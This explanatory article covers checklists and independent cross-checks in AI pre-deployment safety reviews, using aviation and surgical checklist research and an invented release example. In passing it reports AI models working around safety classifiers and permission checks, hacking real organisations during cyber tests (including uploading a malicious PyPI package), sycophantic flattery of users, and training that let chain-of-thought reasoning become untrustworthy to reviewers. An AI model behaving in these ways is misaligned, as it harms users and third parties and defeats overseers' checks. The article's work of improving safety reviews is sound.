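# Checklists and independent cross-checks in safety reviews before an AI model is released

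## What a release review decides and which errors a check can catch

A *pre-deployment review* is the set of tests, reports and sign-offs an AI developer completes before it releases a model or puts it to wide internal use. Staff test what the model can do and test the barriers against misuse, then write up the results for someone with the authority to approve or refuse the release. The review ends in the *release decision*, which is to release, release with conditions, delay, or stop. Many people contribute to a review, and any of them can make a mistake. Two old remedies are the *checklist*, a short written list of items to do or confirm at a fixed point in the work, and the second check, in which another person goes over finished work. Most of the evidence on both comes from aviation, medicine, nuclear operations and spaceflight.

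Written checklists became routine in aviation after a crash. On 30 October 1935 the Boeing Model 299, prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio with a lock still on its elevator, the hinged tail surface that pitches the nose up or down. It climbed too steeply, stalled at about 300 feet and burned on the field, killing two of the five men aboard. Army Air Corps personnel then wrote lists for takeoff, flight, before landing and after landing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013), although *Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations*, a review of the medical literature, credits Boeing. A 1911 army rule had already required the pilot and mechanic to inspect the aeroplane independently before every flight. Hospitals followed some seventy years after the crash. In June 2008 the World Health Organization launched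 a one-page list for surgical teams, and *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* compared 3,733 patients in eight hospitals before the list was introduced with 3,955 afterwards. Major complications fell from 11% to 7%, according to *Safe Surgery Checklist Drops Death and Surgery Complications by One Third*, an announcement by PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the list's effect from that of anything else the hospitals changed in the meantime.

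### The steps of a review

Developers order the steps differently and run some of them at the same time. The sequence below draws on METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. METR is a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and its report compares the policies of twelve companies. A system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a model.

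In the capability tests, staff assess how much harm the model could do if misused. METR found that three dangers recur across the policies: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. Testers try to draw out the most the model can do, often using a version without safeguards, because a weaker test could understate the danger. The answer is rarely a plain yes or no. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

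Testers run safeguard tests on the version of the model that customers will use. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, separate programs (classifiers) that monitor for dangerous exchanges and block them, and limits on who gets access. Testers send harmful requests and count how many succeed. They send harmless ones too, since a model that refuses everything is useless. They also bring in *red teams*, people who deliberately try to get round the safeguards. The two sets of tests therefore often need different versions of the same model, and a reader can conclude little from a result without knowing which version produced it.

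Reviewers also assess alignment, which covers how the model behaves when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. They look for signs that it claims to have finished a task it abandoned, or steps around a restriction that stands in its way, in simulated conversations, training records and logs of the company's own use of the model. In its logs for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that in rare cases, under 0.01% of the responses it monitored, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to get a user's task done.

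The security review concerns theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's classifiers or access limits. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison cover protecting weights.

The policy staff then compare the results with the developer's *frontier safety framework*, its published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level requires. This follows ordinary risk management, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The developer compares the risk it has found with criteria it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses again, repeating this until the risk is acceptable or it calls off the release. The UK government set a demanding standard for the criteria in *Emerging processes for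 frontier AI safety* (2023), saying that thresholds should rest on observations so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. The government added that no set of tests was likely to detect every risk reliably enough.

Developers apply thresholds less strictly in practice. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others add stronger safeguards. Developers often leave no safety margin for test errors. They also tend to judge each danger separately and write down little about how to assess their combined risk.

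Whoever signs off on a release has to combine the review's findings into one decision. Amazon's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has senior leaders review the safeguards report "as part of a go/no-go decision". Outside testers may have a say, though much of the testing still takes place within the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The person who signs also knows what a delay costs. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

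### Three kinds of error

The officers who investigated the Model 299 crash never settled why the control lock was on. Their findings, which appear in the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*, leave several explanations open. The crew may have skipped the step of releasing the lock, or the pilot may have done it wrongly by pressing the handle only part of the way. He may also have pressed it fully and the mechanism stuck, though the board had no evidence that this had ever happened before. The difference matters when designing a check. Asking "controls unlocked?" and hearing "yes" guards against little more than forgetting, while watching the elevator move would catch the problem under any of these explanations. Release reviews are open to both human errors, skipping a step and doing it wrongly, and to a further one, in which every step took place and every result is correct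 but the person who decides draws the wrong conclusion.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and some researchers were working on related problems.

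Checklists work best when a team forgets a test that it normally runs. *A simulation-based randomized trial of ABCDE style cognitive aid*, a study in emergency medicine, cites earlier work in which checklists improved performance mainly by reducing omissions. But the sycophancy test was on nobody's list, so the team could have completed every item, and a second reviewer using the same list would have missed the gap too. Someone from another field is most likely to notice such a gap, such as a psychologist who studies emotional dependence and sees that nobody has tested for it. Once someone has found the gap, adding the missing test to a checklist can keep later reviews from omitting it. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its process after the event.

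Some of the clearest cases of a step done wrongly come from cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks practice targets and should have no route to real ones. A checklist item that records only whether the tests were run would not catch such errors. In August 2026 it emerged that Meta's Muse model had hacked another company during a test. Meta said that a misconfiguration during testing by the security firm Irregular had let the model reach the internet, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In one of these incidents, Anthropic reports, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most people install Python software, while stating in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation.

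A second check can catch this kind of error if the checker directly inspects the network settings or a handful of transcripts. A specialist helps when the fault lies in their field; a network engineer will probably spot an open connection sooner than a language model expert will. How much the checker needs to inspect depends on how common the fault is. For example, in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic accidentally gave the scoring program access to the model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and reviewers can then no longer trust it as a guide to what the model intends. The fault also affected two other models before anyone noticed.

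Redwood Research speculates in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a person reading 100 random samples of the scoring program's input would probably have caught this error. The arithmetic supports that estimate. If 8% of samples contain the error, the chance that 100 random samples include none of them is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error of the same sort affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so 100 random samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected one. In both cases, the checker would also have to know what to look for.

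The GPT-4o update is also an example of wrong judgement. Before the launch, some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good. OpenAI relied on those results and later described the launch as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer, considers trusting the metrics over the testers the biggest mistake. The evidence was also incomplete, because it did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI judged its decision in hindsight, and it does not report how often testers have felt the same unease about updates that proved harmless. Still, the testers' warning was right, and the people who decided to launch had received it.

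A checklist does little against this error, since every item on it may be true. At most, it can require the person who signs to answer a question such as "has any tester raised a concern that nobody has resolved?" A second checker who recalculates the scores will get the same results. Someone from another discipline may help more, because they have learned to give weight to different signs. A clinician, for instance, might treat "slightly off" as a finding to follow up. This is a reasonable expectation, but the effect has not been measured.

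### Detection and trapping

*Detection* means finding an error. *Trapping* means detecting an error and correcting it before it does harm, which is harder. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Boeing's chief test pilot, Leslie Tower, was behind the two pilots of the Model 299 when he realised during the flight that the controls were locked. He tried to release them but could not reach.

The chance of trapping an error is the chance of detecting it multiplied by the chance that someone then corrects it in time. If a check on the last afternoon of a review finds 90% of errors, but the team has time to fix only a third of those, it traps 30% of all errors. A check in the first week that finds only 60% of errors, but leaves time to fix 90% of those, traps 54%.

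Reviewers need the authority to block a release as well as time. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it had some tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a launch. Staff could use such a test to detect a problem and still have no way to stop it before release. They lacked a *stop rule*, a condition written in advance under which the release may not proceed. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies it compared. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

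After release, it is usually too late to catch an error before it affects users. OpenAI completed its rollout on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a return to the older version that took about 24 hours. Although OpenAI responded quickly, users had the flattering model for several days.

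Small slips get through in the same way. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and the next day removed a quotation it had credited to that model but which came from Claude Opus 4.6. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. A mislabelled chart does little damage, but the same confusion of versions during a safeguard test could lead to the release of an unsafe model.

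### An invented release

The following release and its figures are invented. A developer allows 15 working days to review a new model, Alder. Five teams take part: capabilities, safeguards, behaviour, security, and a policy team that compares the others' results with the company's framework. One executive, the release lead, signs on day 15. Under the framework's stop rule, the company may not release the model if it gives harmful answers to more than 1% of a fixed set of 2,000 harmful requests.

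The teams test a saved copy of the model, snapshot A. By day 10 the safeguards team has counted 12 harmful answers, or 0.6%. On day 11 pilot users complain that Alder refuses too many innocent questions about medicines, so engineers give it a short round of extra training. This produces snapshot B on day 12, the copy the public will get.

Reviewers face changes like this one in practice. The UK government suggested in 2023 that developers could carry out a new risk assessment after fine-tuning, such as Alder's extra training. OpenAI concluded that several changes to GPT-4o, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic.

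Any of the three errors can now occur. The behaviour team may not hear about the extra training, so nobody repeats its assessment on B. The safeguards team may repeat its test but send the 2,000 requests to a server still running A. Or every team may test B properly and two testers may remark that it has become oddly eager to agree, but the release lead may decide that the good scores outweigh their remarks.

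On day 13 the safeguards team reports that its second run produced 12 harmful answers, the same number as the first. The extra training may have done no damage, but the team would also expect this result if the requests had gone to snapshot A.

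## What a checklist is for and how a good one is built

Alder's safeguards team could settle the doubt in a minute by looking up which snapshot answered the 2,000 requests. The company's test manual probably includes that step, but few people reopen a manual two days before a deadline. A checklist reminds people of such a step while they still have time to do it. Whether it works depends on what else it lists and when and how people use it.

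### Manuals, forms and safety cases

Airlines keep both checklists and procedure manuals, which explain how to do a task. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) describes an "expanded checklist" that covers the same steps as the cockpit card in more detail. Pilots train with it but do not consult it in flight. The card can be short because its users already know the work. *Checking all the boxes* (Alfred, Barg-Walkow and colleagues, 2024), a review of checklist design for healthcare, makes a similar point about doctors. A cue such as "stabilise blood pressure" is enough only for someone who already knows the procedure.

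A compliance form shows someone outside the team, such as a regulator, that the work was done. It still does so if staff fill it in a week late, but a checklist can prevent problems only if they complete it before the release. In practice the two overlap. Degani and Wiener include quality control by managers and regulators among the purposes of a cockpit checklist, and they had the impression that some airlines kept very long lists only to reassure management and meet legal requirements.

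A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Whoever writes one for Alder would have to explain why 2,000 test requests are a fair sample of what attackers will try, and why a failure rate of 0.6% is tolerable. A checklist can prompt someone to confirm that the argument cites results from the right snapshot, but it cannot show that the argument is sound.

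Before writing a checklist, Alfred and colleagues suggest asking whether people agree on what the tasks are, whether the tasks are tangible, finite, repetitive, actionable and achievable, and whether people commonly miss critical steps. If any answer is no, they recommend looking for another remedy. "Confirm that the tested snapshot is the one going to the public" would probably qualify, but "Confirm that the model is safe enough" would not, because reviewers do not agree on what that task involves.

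Even where a checklist is suitable, a stronger safeguard may be available, such as a *forcing function*, which blocks the error by design. For example, release software could refuse to publish any snapshot without its own test results. Alfred and colleagues rank checklists below forcing functions and above policies, training or vigilance alone, and note that checklists are usually easier to introduce. They based their questions on the literature, their own experience and comments from human factors experts, but did not test them with hospital staff.

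### Which items belong, and how many

On 16 August 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet took off from Detroit without extending its flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. It crashed, killing 156 people. Earl Wiener, who studied human error in aviation, told the investigators that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist. Degani and Wiener's *Cockpit Checklists* (1993) reports the study that followed. They watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline, without telling the crews exactly what they were studying. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and searched databases of accidents and incidents. They did not aim to produce statistics. Their design guidelines are advice based on the failures they saw, and they did not test whether checklists that follow the guidelines prevent more errors.

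Degani and Wiener found two views on what belongs on a checklist. An engineer might argue that a list meant to confirm the aircraft is ready should cover every setting. Others argued that pilots skip or rush a long list, so it should cover only what matters most. People disagreed even about the shoulder harness. Some considered it critical, while others thought fastening it was second nature and forgetting it was very unlikely to cause an accident.

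Boeing kept its 757 checklist short by listing only steps whose omission would directly harm normal operation and leaving out anything the aircraft's computer already monitored. Not every airline followed this approach. Degani and Wiener compared two that flew the 757 and found that one had 50 checklist items between engine start and takeoff, while the other had 13. They thought the shorter list better suited to human limits, but a crew using it could miss a wrong setting that it omits. They insisted that even a short list include the *critical items*, which pilots call "killer items", because missing any one of them could by itself cause serious harm.

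Long lists also give people more chances to miss something. Some older aircraft had 76 items on the list before engine start, and many pilots complained of skipping items by accident. Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear plants that operators miss about 1 item in 100 when they have no way to tick items off, and about 3 in 1,000 when they do. If misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one of 50 items is about 40% without ticks and 14% with them. For 13 items, the chances are about 12% and 4%. The real difference between long and short lists may be larger, because the same nuclear research suggests that people are more likely to overlook any given item on a longer list. Degani and Wiener recommend dividing a long list by stage of the work and grouping the items within each part by system.

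The right length also depends on how often people use the list. Pilots on short routes may go through a checklist up to ten times a day, and Degani and Wiener found that a long one could tempt them to do only the items they thought critical. Long-haul crews, who use it once or twice a day, objected less to detail. An AI developer that releases a model every few months would use its release checklist even less often, so its staff can probably tolerate a longer one.

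### Order and wording

Checklist items should follow the order of the work. In a cockpit they should also follow the layout of the panels, because a pilot whose hand moves steadily across them is less likely to skip an item. The order also has to fit the timing of work done outside the cockpit. Degani and Wiener quote a report about a crew at Denver who reached the fuel item before the aircraft had its fuel. They put the item off, finished the rest of the list, took off without refuelling and noticed about ten minutes into the flight. According to the report, the fuel was late for about three quarters of the airline's departures there. A paper list can't remind anyone about a postponed item. A release checklist would have the same weakness if it called for the security team's result before that team had finished.

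Critical items should come as early in a checklist as possible, even if this disrupts the order, because an interruption becomes more likely as the list goes on. The crew of Delta Flight 1141 at Dallas–Fort Worth had a checklist that put the flaps in a short section after the start of the last engine. They received clearance to move onto the runway within 15 seconds of beginning that engine start, and they hurried through the remaining items. The aircraft took off with its flaps retracted and crashed.

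Degani and Wiener advise against repeating many items, since pilots may take each one less seriously if they know it will come up again. They make an exception for a few critical items that new information can change. At Detroit the crew's runway was changed, which can alter the correct flap setting, and the investigators speculated that the first officer had put off extending the flaps for that reason. The crew then skipped the taxi list and went on to the takeoff list. Boorman (2001) points out in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* that only the taxi list included the flaps. For Alder, the extra training on day 11 is new information of this kind, so a check of the snapshot on day 10 would need repeating once snapshot B existed.

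The expected response matters as much as the item. Many lists that Degani and Wiener examined had "set" or "checked" as the answer, and a pilot can say either word without looking. Degani and Wiener recommend stating the value instead, such as "altimeters, 30.10". One pilot answered "checked and set", took off with the wrong speed setting, and later pointed out that reading out the value takes no longer. On Alder's list, the safeguards team would write down the identifier of the snapshot it tested instead of ticking a box marked "correct snapshot".

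A stated value still doesn't prove that anyone looked. On Delta 1141 the first officer answered the flaps item with the correct values, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", less than a second after hearing it, while the flaps were retracted. Many pilots told Degani and Wiener that they had looked at a wrong setting and seen it as the right one. People who know what the answer should be can supply it from memory or expectation.

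### When to use the list, and who is in charge of it

Someone has to remember to start a checklist. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener observed relied on their own cues, such as the closing of the passenger doors. That habit may have contributed to the Detroit accident. Northwest crews usually completed the taxi checklist within a minute or two of starting to move, but distractions delayed this crew until the aircraft had passed the places that would normally have reminded them.

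A good time to use a checklist is when people are not busy and can still correct what they find. Degani and Wiener criticise airlines that scheduled the takeoff list on the runway or just before it, when the crew were also listening to the controller and watching for other aircraft. They recommend finishing critical checks earlier, and warn that pressure to leave on time leads crews to rush or skip the list. For a release, this is a reason to use the list on day 12 or 13 rather than an hour before the release lead signs.

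Airlines make a particular person, normally the captain or the pilot flying, responsible for calling for each checklist. That person has to judge whether the others are free to attend to it. As a backup, Northwest's rules required the first officer to ask about a checklist when the captain did not call for it. The backup did not help on the Detroit flight, where one pilot had quietly taken over the other's role. The captain called for the first checklist but none of the next three, and the first officer never asked about them.

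Degani and Wiener also recommend that the pilot reading a checklist announce when it is finished, for example by saying "before start checklist complete", and that the card include these words as its final item. When cards left them out, pilots often skipped or mumbled the announcement. With the announcement, everyone can move on to the next task knowing the list is finished. A colleague who has been talking on the radio has no other reliable way to know this.

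A computer can take over part of this. Boorman, who worked for Boeing, counted 15 ways in which paper checklists fail and judged that the electronic checklist in Boeing's 777 prevents or reduces all but one. The electronic checklist moves to the first unfinished item and does not show "complete" until every item is done. It can also sense the position of many switches. He and a colleague studied 81 accidents from 1978 onwards and estimated that such a checklist would have prevented about 15 of them. Boorman acknowledges that the two were not impartial, and the figure depends on their own estimates of probability. Even so, software could help in a release review by reading the snapshot's identifier from the server, so that nobody has to type it.

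### Evidence from surgery

Researchers have measured the effect of checklists on outcomes most often in surgery. The WHO list has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. In the eight-hospital study that accompanied its launch, *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Complications fell at every hospital, but the drop was statistically significant at only three.

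*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) found no such benefit. Ontario had encouraged all its hospitals to adopt a checklist, and the study used health records from 101 of them to compare 109,341 operations in the three months before adoption with 106,370 in the three months after. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and chance could explain both changes.

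By contrast, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) found fewer complications with the list in a trial at two Norwegian hospitals. In this *stepped-wedge* trial, five surgical specialties began without the list and adopted it one after another in random order, so for much of the trial some had it and others did not. Complications fell from 19.9% of 2,212 operations without the list to 11.5% of 2,263 with it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance.

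*Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013) tested a different kind of checklist, which a team reads from during an emergency. Seventeen operating-room teams went through 106 simulated crises, each team using checklists for some and working from memory in the others. The teams missed 6% of life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them. Because the same teams did worse without the checklists, this is good evidence that having one in hand prevents omissions. However, the crises were simulated, so the trial cannot show how many patients would have lived.

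### Why the studies disagree

Staff may not use the list properly, or at all. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff left it blank in 38% of emergency operations and made the pause before incision in only 67%. Even in the eight-hospital study, teams carried out all six measured safety steps for only 57% of patients after the list was introduced, up from 34%. Ontario's records could show when a hospital adopted a list, but not how its surgeons used it. Poor use could explain the Ontario result, though a supporter of checklists could say the same of any disappointing trial. An organisation considering a compulsory list also needs to know how people respond to such an order.

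The studies also counted complications differently. In the eight-hospital study, each site had a trained data collector who worked on nothing else, while the Ontario researchers relied on routine records, which can miss complications. This may help explain why the complication rate before the checklist was 11% at the eight hospitals and under 4% in Ontario. A shortage of patients alone doesn't explain Ontario's result, because its 95% confidence interval for complications runs from a 10% fall in the odds to a 3% rise, which excludes the 36% fall at the eight hospitals. The interval for deaths is wider and includes a fall of up to 20%.

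Surgery may have been getting safer anyway. The eight-hospital researchers kept their study under a year and argued that no background trend could have produced so large a change so quickly. The Norwegian design deals with this possibility better, because a general improvement would also have helped the specialties still waiting for the checklist. But it included only five specialties, so an unrelated change in one or two could have affected the result. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were being studied. The eight-hospital researchers found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the room, which counts against a simple version of this explanation.

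Finally, the benefit may have come from teamwork. None of the eight hospitals held routine team briefings before the study. With the list, surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists began to introduce themselves by name and discuss what might go wrong. Atul Gawande, the study's senior author, told the Harvard Gazette (*Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third*, 2009) that the results pointed to substantial gaps in both teamwork and safety practices. The figures for each hospital in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* show how hard it is to separate the two.

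| Hospital | Patients who received all six measured steps, before → after | Patients with complications, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% → 55.3% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% → 51.0% | 13.5% → 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% → 63.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% → 18.1% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% → 51.7% | 6.1% → 3.6% |

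At hospital 1, teams were already carrying out the six steps for nearly every patient and did not improve on this, yet complications fell by two fifths. The cause must be something the researchers did not measure, which could be the briefings, whose frequency nobody recorded, or a trend or luck. Hospital 5 offers better evidence that the checklist items themselves help. Its score for completing all six steps stayed at zero because staff did not assess patients' airways, which was one of the six. But the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

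The explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply at different hospitals. If much of the benefit comes from conversation, a developer that has one person fill in the list alone would lose that part of the benefit.

Recent reviews give limited help in choosing between these explanations. *Transforming surgical care and safety*, which covers low- and middle-income countries, credits the WHO list with reducing errors, improving teamwork and saving lives. It is a narrative review, which describes studies without combining their results statistically. Two reviews on orthopaedics, *Best Practices for Surgical Safety in Orthopaedics* and *Implementation of Surgical Safety Checklists in Orthopaedic Surgery*, are also narrative. The second selected articles partly by how often others had cited them, which favours well-known results.

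### When lists multiply

Critics object that organisations keep adding checks until nobody takes them seriously. Rae and colleagues (2018) named this problem "safety clutter", by which they meant safety work that accumulates and persists without making the operation safer. Degani and Wiener had seen the same problem in aviation almost thirty years earlier. They wrote that the checklist could become a "dumping site", where people added items to resolve discipline problems or to show managers and regulators that a particular problem was settled.

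Degani and Wiener describe an airline whose 757s twice landed with flight attendants standing in the aisle. The "no smoking" sign came on automatically when the wheels went down, which was the attendants' signal to prepare the cabin. After these incidents, a government inspector had the pilots switch on the sign by hand and added the step to the landing checklist. This gave the pilots another task during one of the busiest parts of the flight. Degani and Wiener argue that each such addition may solve the immediate problem but makes pilots value the whole list less.

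Managers have more incentive to add checklist items than to remove them, because adding an item after an incident shows that they acted, while removing one would be hard to defend if an accident followed. Degani and Wiener remark that legal departments will always want doubtful items included. AI developers are open to the same pressure. OpenAI had good reason to add sycophancy tests after the GPT-4o episode, but if developers add a test after every incident and never remove any, reviewers will have less time for each.

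People who repeat a check often can also start doing it by rote. Pilots described going through the list as "sing-song", with answers given from memory. Degani and Wiener watched a flight engineer recite his lists for a whole trip while the card stayed wedged in the edge of his panel. Alfred and colleagues warn of "checklist fatigue" and over-reliance on lists, though they know of no reported case in which a checklist harmed a patient.

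The usual response is to cut items. One airline liked the 757's minimal list so much that it shortened the lists for its older 737s to match. But at an airline with a minimal list, Degani and Wiener saw two of six 757 crews skip the in-flight checklists entirely on one leg. They thought the list's brevity had tempted the crews to memorise it. Both flights were short, followed a long one and were the crew's last of the day, so tiredness may also have contributed.

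Testing a checklist before adopting it can reveal items that people find unclear or cannot complete at the planned moment. The team behind the WHO list insisted that checklists be short, extremely simple and "carefully tested in the real world", according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*. Alfred and colleagues recommend simulations and say that even a small number of users can expose problems. A developer could try a draft list on the records of its last release to see which items nobody can answer.

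A checklist also needs an owner who can both add and remove items. *Study: Safety checklist reduces mortality*, a trade-press report on the eight-hospital results, relays advice that hospitals find a "champion" in the operating room and let clinicians lead. Alfred and colleagues add that someone must keep the list up to date and remove items that are no longer useful.

A removal date gives the owner a reason to review an item. For example, an item added after an incident could lapse after a year unless someone argues for keeping it. This suits minor items better than critical ones. Most crews set their flaps correctly, so the flaps item may go years without catching an error, and an owner who judged it by how many errors it caught would delete it. A better test is how much harm would follow if people forgot the step and nothing else caught the mistake.

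## Read-do and flow-then-check procedures

Pilots can use the flaps item on a takeoff checklist in two ways. In a *read-do* procedure, one pilot reads out "flaps" before anyone sets them. In a *flow-then-check* procedure, also called do-confirm, the pilots first set the flaps from habit as part of a practised sequence of actions, the *flow*, and then use the checklist item to confirm the setting. The wording may be the same in both, but the procedure determines which steps the list must contain and how many chances the crew has to notice a missed one.

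### One cockpit task done both ways

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a study for NASA, describes how one airline's crews prepare the aircraft during descent. The pilot who is flying calls for the "in-range" checklist. The other pilot, called the monitoring pilot, first runs a flow from memory, which includes switching on the seat belt sign, checking the cabin pressurisation and scanning the flight instruments for failure flags. The monitoring pilot then turns to the checklist and checks the sign and the pressurisation again, but the list does not include the instrument scan.

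The monitoring pilot might instead skip the flow and start with the list. The pilot reads the seat belt item and switches on the sign, reads the pressurisation item and checks the gauge, and after the last item announces that the checklist is complete. Every item is done, but nobody has scanned the instruments or looked at the sign or the pressurisation a second time.

Airlines leave steps off flow-then-check lists on purpose. The FAA's *AC 120-71B* (2017), guidance from the US aviation regulator, describes a list that repeats only the most critical items in the flow and items that confirm the pilots did the flow correctly. A single "representative item" can stand for a group of actions. For instance, if all the engine indications are normal, the crew must have completed the engine start sequence, so the list need not repeat each step. This kind of list works well as confirmation but badly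 as instructions. A read-do list has to include every step, because its users do only what they read.

### The usual rule

Airlines generally use flow-then-check for routine work and read-do for emergencies. *Cockpit Checklist Fundamentals*, a research brief from the consultancy PRISM Solutions, quotes an FAA order that tells inspectors not to approve doing the steps first and verifying them afterwards for emergency procedures, unless the airline has "substantial evidence" that it works there.

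This is because a flow depends on memory. Pilots prepare for landing on every flight, so they know the steps well and can do them quickly. But they may never have dealt with a real engine fire, and stress makes it harder to recall their training. PRISM Solutions cites a study in which pilots made many errors when recalling emergency steps even without stress. In the simulated surgical crises described earlier, teams missed far fewer life-saving steps when they read from a checklist. However, that trial compared reading with memory alone, so it did not test whether the teams would have done as well by acting first and checking the list afterwards.

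Read-do also takes time. According to PRISM Solutions, Canadian investigators estimated that the smoke and fire checklists on Swissair Flight 111 could have taken 30 minutes or more to complete. The aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew first noticed an unusual smell. Airlines therefore ask pilots to memorise the first one to three steps for a few emergencies, such as a sudden loss of cabin pressure, and to read the rest.

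### Two chances to notice an omission

The argument for flow-then-check is that it gives the pilot two chances to complete each listed step, once during the flow and once when reading the list. Suppose a pilot forgets 1 step in 100 during a flow and overlooks 1 item in 100 on a list. With read-do, the pilot relies on the list alone and misses 1 listed step in 100. With flow-then-check, a listed step stays undone only if the pilot makes both mistakes on it, which happens once in 10,000 steps if the mistakes are unrelated.

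Dismukes and Berman saw a flight crew use a checklist as a second chance to catch an omission. The captain should have tuned his navigation radio for the landing system before or during the approach briefing, but he didn't. The crew discovered this when they reached the item for the radios on the approach checklist.

The two mistakes are often related, though. A pilot who has just finished a flow expects every item to be right and may overlook a wrong one. If the pilot overlooks half of the items that the flow missed, 1 listed step in 200 stays undone, which is only twice as good as read-do. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), a magazine article about the same study, describes a flight on which this happened. A few of the airline's 737s needed an extra pressurisation setting after engine start, and the first officer left it out, perhaps from habit formed on the more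 common aircraft. The pilots then failed to notice the omission on two checklists that covered that panel.

A similar omission contributed to the crash of a Helios Airways 737 on 14 August 2005. Maintenance staff had apparently left the pressurisation system in its manual position. The pilots missed this during their preflight procedures and again on two later checklists. They lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed, and all 121 people aboard died.

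Skipping the flow is most harmful when a step is not on the list. In the example above, a pilot who runs the flow forgets such a step 1 time in 100, while a pilot who works only from the list misses it every time.

### Sixty flights from the jump seat

Dismukes and Berman studied how often crews depart from procedures like these on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 flights between 2005 and 2008. The flights covered three airlines and six types of aircraft, although one airline accounted for only two of the flights. He studied each airline's manual beforehand, took notes by hand during the flight and wrote a narrative afterwards. The two researchers then used the narratives to code each departure from procedure. They mostly called these departures "deviations" rather than "errors", because some may have been appropriate and others hard to avoid. For example,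 a pilot might miss a routine callout because an air traffic controller was speaking.

They counted 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, ranging from 1 to 38. Of these, 314 were in primary procedures, meaning the work of operating the aircraft, such as setting its systems or entering a route. Another 391 were in monitoring. More than half of those were callouts that a pilot made late or not at all, most often the call at 1,000 feet before the aircraft levels off. The remaining 194 were in the use of checklists.

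| Checklist deviation | Number | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-then-check run as read-do | 48 | 1 |
| Pilot answered without looking | 43 | 7 |
| Item omitted, incomplete or done wrongly | 42 | 6 |
| List started at a poor time | 31 | 4 |
| List done from memory | 17 | 0 |
| List not started when due | 13 | 10 |
| Total | 194 | 28 |

The most common checklist deviation was thus to skip the flow and use the list to do the work. Someone corrected this in only one of 48 cases, but someone corrected a pilot's failure to call for a list in 10 of 13. A missing call may be easier to notice because the other pilot expects it, whereas a crew that skips the flow still reads the list aloud, gives the right answers and announces that it is complete. The other pilot may also see nothing wrong with skipping the flow.

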